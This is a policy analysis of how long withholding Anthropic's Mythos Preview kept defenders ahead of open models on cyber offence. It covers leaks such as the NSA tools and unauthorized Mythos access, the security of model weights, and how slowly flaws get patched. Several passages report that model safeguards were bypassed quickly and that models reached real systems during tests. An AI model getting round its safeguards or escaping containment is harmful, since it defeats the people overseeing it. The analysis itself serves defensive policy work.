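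Whether Kimi K3 had caught up with Mythos Preview depends on what an attacker needs. Kimi K3 may have been enough for a criminal who can try ten small, badly defended companies and needs only one success. It would have been little help to someone looking for a new way to break into Chrome.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the model, concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived." The main evidence is that GLM-5.3 built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In the report's tests, simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

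Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it makes the early warning about Mythos Preview look right and a competitor look careless. But Z.ai's own results also support it. The company reports in its Hugging Face description of GLM-5.3 that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploitation.

Z.ai got this improvement in about two months, entirely by post-training an existing base model. Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practice cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet GLM-5.3 built exploits that Kimi K3 could not. An open model that seems too weak to be dangerous may therefore gain a dangerous ability from one more round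 of post-training, which anyone with its weights and enough computing power can attempt.

GLM-5.3 did less well on broader tests. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index to place GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. By that measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, probably because the index covers many skills and GLM-5.3's biggest gains were in exploitation.

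Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 24, and its weights followed in November. In December, AISI found that it performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defenses than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

- *Doing Life* is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The attacker starts inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10.
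- *Doing Life Advanced* makes the attacker start outside, with no password and only a vulnerable website to aim at. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21, though the two did about equally well on average.
- *Zero Energy* has no deliberately planted way in. Both models failed in all 12 attempts.

With so few attempts, the tests could miss a modest difference between the models. They also left out exploit development, which Moonshot deliberately weakened in Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Maier (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a company's network but be much worse at attacking a browser.

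AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held." The best closed models had also improved by then. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every run they completed. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to reach this level during 2027.

### Closed rivals caught up sooner

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks. In results AISI published on April 30, GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

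That conclusion was too strong. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which clearly beat GPT-5.5. In CAISI's July figures, which model did better depended on the task. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6 percent for Mythos Preview, but on ExploitBench it scored 40.7 percent to Mythos Preview's 57.2.

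In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version it reserved for selected defenders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the updated model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic's partners were no longer the only defenders with a model this capable, but attackers could not benefit from OpenAI's model unless they got into its program.

The public version of GPT-5.5 was a bigger threat to the head start. Its safeguards hindered attackers, but AISI's testers had needed only six hours to find a way around an early version of them. A skilled attacker might have used GPT-5.5 as a substitute in the spring to break into a weak network, while a less skilled one would more likely have waited for a model that did not refuse. The time at which attackers obtain an adequate substitute, $T_S$ in Commey's condition for a head start, therefore varies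 from attacker to attacker.

### The length of the lead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Counting from that date gives four answers:

| Model | Sign that it had caught up | When people could use it | Time after April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 | By April 30 | Under 1 month |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, but built no complete exploit | Weights due July 27 | 3.6 months |
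| GLM-5.3 (open) | Built nearly as many complete exploits on ExploitBench | Weights about August 28 | 4.7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Matched the successor, Mythos 5, on simulated networks | Weights due November 4 | 6.9 months |

The figure for GLM-5.3 is the most useful, because building exploits was Mythos Preview's clearest advantage and anyone could download GLM-5.3. It is also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, the company predicted that many others would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one arrived in less than three months.

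The 4.7-month lead applies only to defenders who had Mythos Preview from the first day. The power companies, hospitals and others that began joining on June 2 had at most 2.9 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Ordinary business customers could first scan their code with Mythos 5 in August, the same month attackers could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic had a longer lead than any of them, because it had used Mythos Preview to find many flaws before the announcement. Z.ai and its chosen security partners likewise had GLM-5.3 before the weights came out.

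When developers withhold a model, measuring the lag from its public release can understate defenders' head start. Suppose a company gives a model to defenders in January and to the public in May, and an open model matches it in June. The lag from public release is one month, but defenders had the model for five months before the open model matched it.

The measured lag also depends on how hard testers work to improve a model's performance. AISI says its July tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. Its limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on The Last Ones also puts models that need a lot of text to reason at a disadvantage. An attacker with time and money can raise the limit, and open models make that cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85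 with Opus 4.6.

Better software around a model can also shorten the lead. In June, AISLE said that its system was already beating Mythos in several tests, though this is a company's account of its own product. But benchmarks can make the lead look shorter than it is. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3, an open model, to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of other work.

AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Comparing open models with these unguarded versions is the right way to estimate how long chosen defenders stay ahead, because those defenders get much of that ability. But a criminal will compare open models with the guarded public versions, and may prefer an open model long before it matches the best closed one.

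### Whether withholding makes the lead longer

A competitor can copy part of a model's skill through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, so withholding the model should make copying harder.

Kimi K3's uneven abilities fit this theory. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned general knowledge and programming from Claude models' answers but few exploits, because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for them. That would explain why Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on general tests but scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench, where those models averaged 76 percent.

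Moonshot probably didn't learn much from Fable 5. The model had been public for less than three weeks when Kimi K3 came out, because Anthropic had switched it off for most of June. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, but it may also have given Kimi K3 little training in exploitation.

Other models were open to copying for longer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. If it did distill them, the copy was incomplete, since GLM-5.2 earned only a little more than half as many points on ExploitBench as either model. A White House memo from April argued that distilled models generally fall short of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that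 this is no longer consistently true and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

A developer can also teach a model to hack without training it on another model's answers. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model can practice and learn from its successes. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 this way, and Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than Kimi K3. Withholding Mythos Preview could not prevent either company's training.

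The announcement may even have encouraged competitors. Anthropic told every other developer that a language model could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and a company can invest in a goal with less risk when it knows the goal is reachable. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. But a company might say that about a model it would have built anyway. Z.ai also says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training, which suggests that it was not only trying to match Mythos. And OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before April 7, since the model came out within weeks of that date.

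Open models have so far matched withheld models almost as quickly as public ones, which suggests that withholding does not slow competitors much. GLM-5.2 took 4.3 months to match Opus 4.6, a public model. Among withheld models, GLM-5.3 took 4.7 months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro took between 4.5 and 5 months to match Mythos 5 on simulated networks, depending on whether one counts to its launch or to the publication of its weights. Three cases measured with different tests cannot rule out a small effect. Withholding may also have made the models harder to copy while their announcement encouraged competitors, so that the two effects canceled out. Still, a developer that withholds a model should plan for a lead of about five months, and less if it takes time to bring defenders in.

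A developer could try to avoid encouraging competitors by withholding a model without announcing it. The developer would then have to find and report flaws mostly by itself, because it could hardly recruit 50 organizations to help without competitors hearing about the model.

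## Whether what is withheld can be kept from leaking

Defenders keep a lead of about five months only if attackers have to wait for a model of their own. Attackers could instead steal the withheld model, or use it through someone who has permission. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem with the exploits they keep secret. The best-known failure is the NSA's loss of its hacking tools, which became public in stages from August 2016.

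### How the NSA's tools became public

On August 13, 2016, an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA exploits, mostly for breaking into firewalls. The newest files dated from 2013. Cisco, which makes some of those firewalls, confirmed that one exploit used a flaw it had not known about, so its customers had been exposed for about three years.

The group said it had better tools and offered to auction them. It promised to publish everything if bids reached one million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million, but bidders sent only about two. In October it gave up the auction and asked for donations, and in December it offered the tools for sale one by one. On January 8, 2017, it advertised a set of Windows exploits and published a list of them. The national security blog emptywheel notes in *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) that the listed tools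 matched the ones the group later released, down to the version numbers.

Microsoft had already fixed many of the flaws behind these tools, some of them years before. On March 14 it patched several more, including the one behind *EternalBlue*, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. EternalBlue let an attacker take over a computer without a password or any action by the user. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published it along with the other Windows tools.

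By then the NSA had known for at least 96 days exactly which tools the group might release. On the day of the release, Microsoft said that only reporters had contacted it about the published material. But Microsoft had already fixed nearly all the flaws, several of them that year, so emptywheel infers that the NSA had probably warned the company earlier.

The NSA had used EternalBlue for at least five years, according to *Some non-lessons from WannaCry*, a post by the security company Errata Security republished on malware.news. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* cites a Washington Post report in which former employees said officials considered the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about it. The former employees compared using the exploit to "fishing with dynamite." Others in the agency thought that disclosing the flaw would amount to disarmament.

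The US government has never publicly explained how it lost the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files over two decades, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Reuters reported another theory, that an NSA employee had left tools on a computer used in an operation.

An agency can also reveal an exploit just by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, five months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought Buckeye might have observed an NSA attack and reconstructed the tools from it.

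### WannaCry and NotPetya

On May 12, 2017, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It was a *worm*, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it did so using EternalBlue. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 infected computers in 150 countries. The risk-modeling company Cyence estimated that losses could reach $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

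British hospitals were among the worst affected. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the damage when he found a web address in the worm's code and registered it, which stopped the worm from spreading.

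NotPetya followed on June 27. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It reached international companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers and lost up to $300 million. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. That is twenty times the cost of a leak in the invented firewall example.

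### Retention or slow patching

Critics blame these attacks on the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret. Techdirt argues that the agency disclosed the flaw only when it could no longer prevent its release, and that the outcome could have been much worse if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit before Microsoft had a patch.

The Errata Security post answers that worms also follow ordinary disclosures. The Blaster worm of 2003 and the Conficker worm of 2008 both used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Blaster's makers had little to work from except the patch, yet the worm appeared 26 days later. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit, so having the exploit doesn't seem to have saved its makers much time. By this reasoning, the NSA is responsible only for harm done before the patch, because the rest would probably have happened anyway.

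WannaCry fits this account well. The patch had been available for 59 days when the worm struck. The National Audit Office found that the infected health organizations were running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, although the health service's technology agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April.

But the post assumes that the NSA would have disclosed the flaw at about the time it did. If the agency had reported it five years earlier, a worm might have followed that patch too, but by 2017 far fewer computers would have lacked the fix. A hospital may well be two months behind on its updates, but five years is much less likely. Because the NSA kept the flaw secret, thieves also had a working exploit for at least seven months before anyone could install a patch. Nobody knows how much they or their customers used it in that time.

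Slow patching explains less of the harm from NotPetya, which could also spread to fully patched computers. Once inside a network, it collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole company. The first victims were infected when they installed an update from a supplier they trusted.

Even the Errata Security post, which defends the NSA on most points, concedes that perhaps an agency shouldn't have such weapons if it can't keep them secret. The CIA couldn't keep its hacking tools secret either. On March 7, 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch, WikiLeaks began publishing *Vault 7*, thousands of documents about the CIA's tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them. An internal CIA review found that employees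 had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency might never have noticed the loss if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

Thieves who publish what they steal do a different kind of harm from those who keep it. The Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue for months before April 2017 without any known mass attack. When they published it that month, North Korean and Russian hackers got it at once. A spy agency that stole an AI model would probably keep it to itself, which would harm the agency's targets but would not give the model to every criminal.

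### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly without authorization since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. They got in by combining a contractor's access with information leaked from another company.

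The group collects information about unreleased AI models, and the source said it had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members used Mythos Preview for harmless tests such as building simple websites. Meanwhile, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no access to the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

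At first Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a vendor's environment. It had found no sign that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic gave more detail in a risk report in August. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The dates and the vendors' involvement suggest that this was the incident Bloomberg had described. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the model's weights or any customer data.

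The fast response is less reassuring because Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Two weeks is a long time to have access to a model that can build an exploit overnight. The same article reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such vendors, which vetted them without Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

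A dangerous model can leak without causing harm if the people who get access only want to build websites, but then the developer was lucky. The technology blog post *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (Daring Fireball, 2026) leaves out this possibility when it argues that either the model is dangerous and the breach was a colossal failure, or the breach was unimportant and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

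The blog also asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies don't have access too. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, went further, telling Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The breach shows that a capable spy agency could have got in, perhaps by the same route. But nobody has published evidence that one did, and Anthropic denies that anyone took the weights, which such an agency would want most.

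### What a developer can undo after a leak

The harm from a leak depends partly on what leaks. Nobody can take back a published exploit, but installing a patch protects a computer from it. The EternalBlue exploit, for example, is still on the internet but doesn't work on an updated Windows machine.

A developer can cut off an intruder who is using a hosted model, as Anthropic did in April. If it kept records, it can also look up what the intruder asked for and warn the makers of any software involved. Cutting off access stops the intruder from building more exploits with the model, but the developer can't recover those already built.

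Stolen weights are the worst of these losses, because the thief can keep finding new flaws for as long as the model is useful. The developer can't patch a stolen model, and the thief can cheaply remove its safeguards, as Anthropic's team did with GLM-5.3. The damage is limited because the model loses its edge as others catch up. If thieves had taken Mythos Preview's weights in April, they would have had a lead of about five months over people using open models, at least in building exploits. They would also have needed expensive computers to run it, which would stop many criminals but not a state.

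In 2023, Meta lost control of the weights of its language model LLaMA. It announced the model on February 24 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running a small version of the model on laptops. LLaMA was far too weak to be much use for hacking, so the leak did little obvious damage. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use.

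The reports of unpatched flaws that a withheld model has found may be easier to steal than the model's weights. A report is tiny compared with a large model's weights, and it has to go to the maintainers who will fix the flaw, so the developer can't keep every copy in its own buildings. Anyone who stole Anthropic's reports in April, when almost none of the flaws had a patch, would have had something much like the Shadow Brokers' collection, because some of the reports came with working exploits. The stolen reports would lose value with every patch, though.

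### How well developers protect the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, sets out five security levels according to the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs, who spend a few days and up to $1,000.
2. Individual professional hackers, who spend several weeks and up to $10,000.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders, with about ten experts, several months and up to $1 million.
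4. Leading state agencies in a routine operation, with about 100 experts, a year and up to $10 million.
5. The most capable states when the theft is a top priority, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably require help from governments. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Mythos Preview, puts the leading companies at roughly the third level. They should therefore be able to stop a criminal gang but not a well-resourced state.

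Anthropic's August report broadly agrees. According to ai.rud.is, the report says the company's protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no other leading developer can stop these attackers either. Because its protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, Anthropic may fall short even of RAND's third level.

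One of the ten protections in the report limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's network. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and data can leave for unapproved destinations at no more than one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. Two people also have to approve any access to the weights. How well these protections work is hard to judge because Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten.

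Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. It is renting and building more computing capacity, and its suppliers' security varies. As it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison. Withholding a model probably has the same effect, because a state agency that can't buy access to the best hacking model has a stronger reason to steal it.

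Anthropic had recognized the danger by early April. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It now has to guard against theft and against its own models breaking out of its systems.

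The safest option is to run the model on computers with no connection to other networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not yet focused on physical security to match. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

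In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, outside researchers found nearly 3,000 of the company's unpublished files on the open internet, including a draft post about the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A developer that wants to keep a withheld model's existence secret therefore has to protect its website drafts as well as the model's weights.

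*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the agents did not reach the weights or source code. The separation between business systems and the weights therefore seems to have held against a startup that reported what it found, but a state would have had more time and would not have reported anything.

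The weights are also stored on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that they can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them, and doubts that Anthropic could stop an espionage team inside one of those companies. It is disputed whether Anthropic ever promised to, because its security standard excludes some highly capable attackers. Either way, Anthropic can't secure weights on Amazon's or Google's machines by itself.

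### Why more partners mean more risk

Project Glasswing's members don't need a copy of the weights to use the model, but an outsider could still get access through any member's employees, passwords or suppliers. Lindner thinks thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He said a leak became more likely "the more they add."

A simple calculation shows how fast the risk grows. If each of $n$ partners has the same probability $p$ of letting an outsider in during some period, and their failures are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

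$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that every partner keeps its access safe. These are the results for the 11 outside launch partners, the roughly 50 organizations that began the program, and the 200 or so after the June expansion:

| Chance that any one partner leaks | 11 partners | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 18 percent |
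| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 87 percent |
| 5 percent | 43 percent | 92 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Nobody knows the value of $p$, and it surely differs between a large bank and a small water company. Failures also aren't independent. If many partners rely on the same supplier, a single break-in could expose them all, but the chance of no leak would be higher than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out everyone who isn't a partner. The people who reached Mythos Preview in April came in through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners would not have stopped them.

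Still, the table shows how much security matters as a program grows. With 200 partners, cutting each partner's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the chance of a leak from 87 to 18 percent. Anthropic's security requirements for new members are meant to reduce that risk. After Claude models reached real computer systems during tests run by outside companies, Anthropic also asked those companies to isolate the model from the internet, check the isolation before each test and monitor the model as it works. It is preparing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards.

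The formula is most useful for weights, where a single theft can't be undone and later ones add less harm. That is a reason to keep weights in very few places. For hosted access, the expected number of leaks, $np$, matters more, because the developer can end each one. With 200 partners and a 1 percent chance of a leak from each, the developer should expect two leaks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast the developer notices them and how much an intruder can do before access is cut off.

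A developer can also limit what each leak gives away. A thief who steals a password from a partner with full access to Mythos 5 can ask the model for exploits against anyone. A stolen password for Claude Security, which only scans a customer's own code, would reveal just one company's unpatched flaws, which the thief could exploit until the company fixed them.

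## Whether chosen defenders turn access into repairs

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to repair software. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress on software security. Results since then support this. Companies with a strong model have quickly repaired a good deal of their own code, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November, seven months after it announced Mythos Preview.

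### Open-source code

In addition to the work of Project Glasswing's partners, Anthropic searches open-source projects itself. It calls each distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model reports a *candidate*. Usually one of six outside security firms then reproduces the candidate, decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to the maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

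By May 22, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates of all severities from more than 1,000 projects. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and Anthropic published the most detail about these:

| High and critical flaws only | Number by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587, or 90.6 percent of those checked |
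| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094, or 62.4 percent of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent about 175 of the 530 reports without checking them, relying on the model's rating. It had confirmed another 827 flaws but not yet reported them.

As of the same date, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws of all severities as reported and 97 as patched. High and critical flaws made up a third of the reports but about three-quarters of the patches, so maintainers seem to have fixed the worst ones first.

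Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The recency of the reports no longer explains much of the shortage of patches. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 fixed flaws reported by May 22, more than half of those early reports would still have had no known patch after five months, unless Anthropic has since withdrawn many of them. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

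### Why the counts of fixes disagree

Anthropic publishes two records of this work, a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 ledger entries marked as fixed in early September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives later figures from both records.

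| All severities | May 22 | Late August to early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside firms | – | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Timing probably explains part of the difference. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger at first shows only a hash of each finding, and Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. In May, Anthropic said this period ends around 45 days after a patch becomes available. A flaw that maintainers have just patched may therefore appear as patched on the dashboard while the ledger still lists it as reported.

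But timing can't explain the whole gap between the two counts. Anthropic already knew of 421 patches by early September, and the waiting period for nearly all of them should have ended by November 2, yet the ledger still marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, and Garrity found that the company's lists of public advisories didn't match each other either. The absence of about 200 fixes from the ledger remains unexplained. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably closer to the true number, but outsiders can check only the fixes that Anthropic has revealed.

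VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure." This is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

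VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people found the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw it had already recorded itself. These repeat entries made extra work for maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. In November, Anthropic counted only 3,225, after removing duplicates and reports it had withdrawn.

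VulnCheck is right to question how Anthropic calculates the share of reviewed candidates that are real flaws, which rose from 91.4 to 94.2 percent between August and November. During that time the outside firms reviewed 1,368 more candidates, but the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433. Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or how it counts, so the higher rate doesn't show that the models became more accurate. The rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

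### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla made 271 fixes with Mythos Preview, all in a single version of Firefox. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them Cloudflare fixed.

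The largest figure for the program has the same gap, because it counts verified flaws rather than repairs. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's open-source work added 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had a high or critical rating by October. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, but it hasn't published how many flaws the partners have repaired.

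Companies might patch faster than volunteers. Mozilla's engineers, for example, know Firefox and are paid to work on it. They don't have to persuade a stranger that a report deserves attention, and they decide when the next version comes out.

In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its product for scanning a customer's own code, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using the public model Opus 4.7 rather than Mythos Preview. That is over three times the number of patches Anthropic knew of in open-source code by November. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and a flaw in one company's private code usually endangers fewer people than a flaw in Firefox or Linux.

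Still, these companies could begin repairs without the withheld model. The figure supports Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and it weakens the argument that defenders needed Mythos Preview to make progress. Where the people who write patches are already busy, a model that finds more flaws mostly adds to their backlog. It helps them more if it also raises fewer false alarms or finds dangerous flaws that a public model would miss. Anthropic says Mythos Preview does find some dangerous flaws of this kind.

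Customers made the 2,100 repairs while Anthropic was withholding the ability to build exploits, so the repairs aren't evidence against withholding it. They suggest that a developer can offer scanning and patching widely while limiting exploit-building to a few users. Claude Security has worked this way with Mythos 5 since August, and SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve every fix.

### Where the work gets stuck

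In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company said that checking the rest was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity."

Assessing reports also slows maintainers. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk about his work on curl, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Good reports take longer than bad ones because a maintainer can dismiss an invented bug at a glance but has to work through a plausible one to learn whether an attacker could use it.

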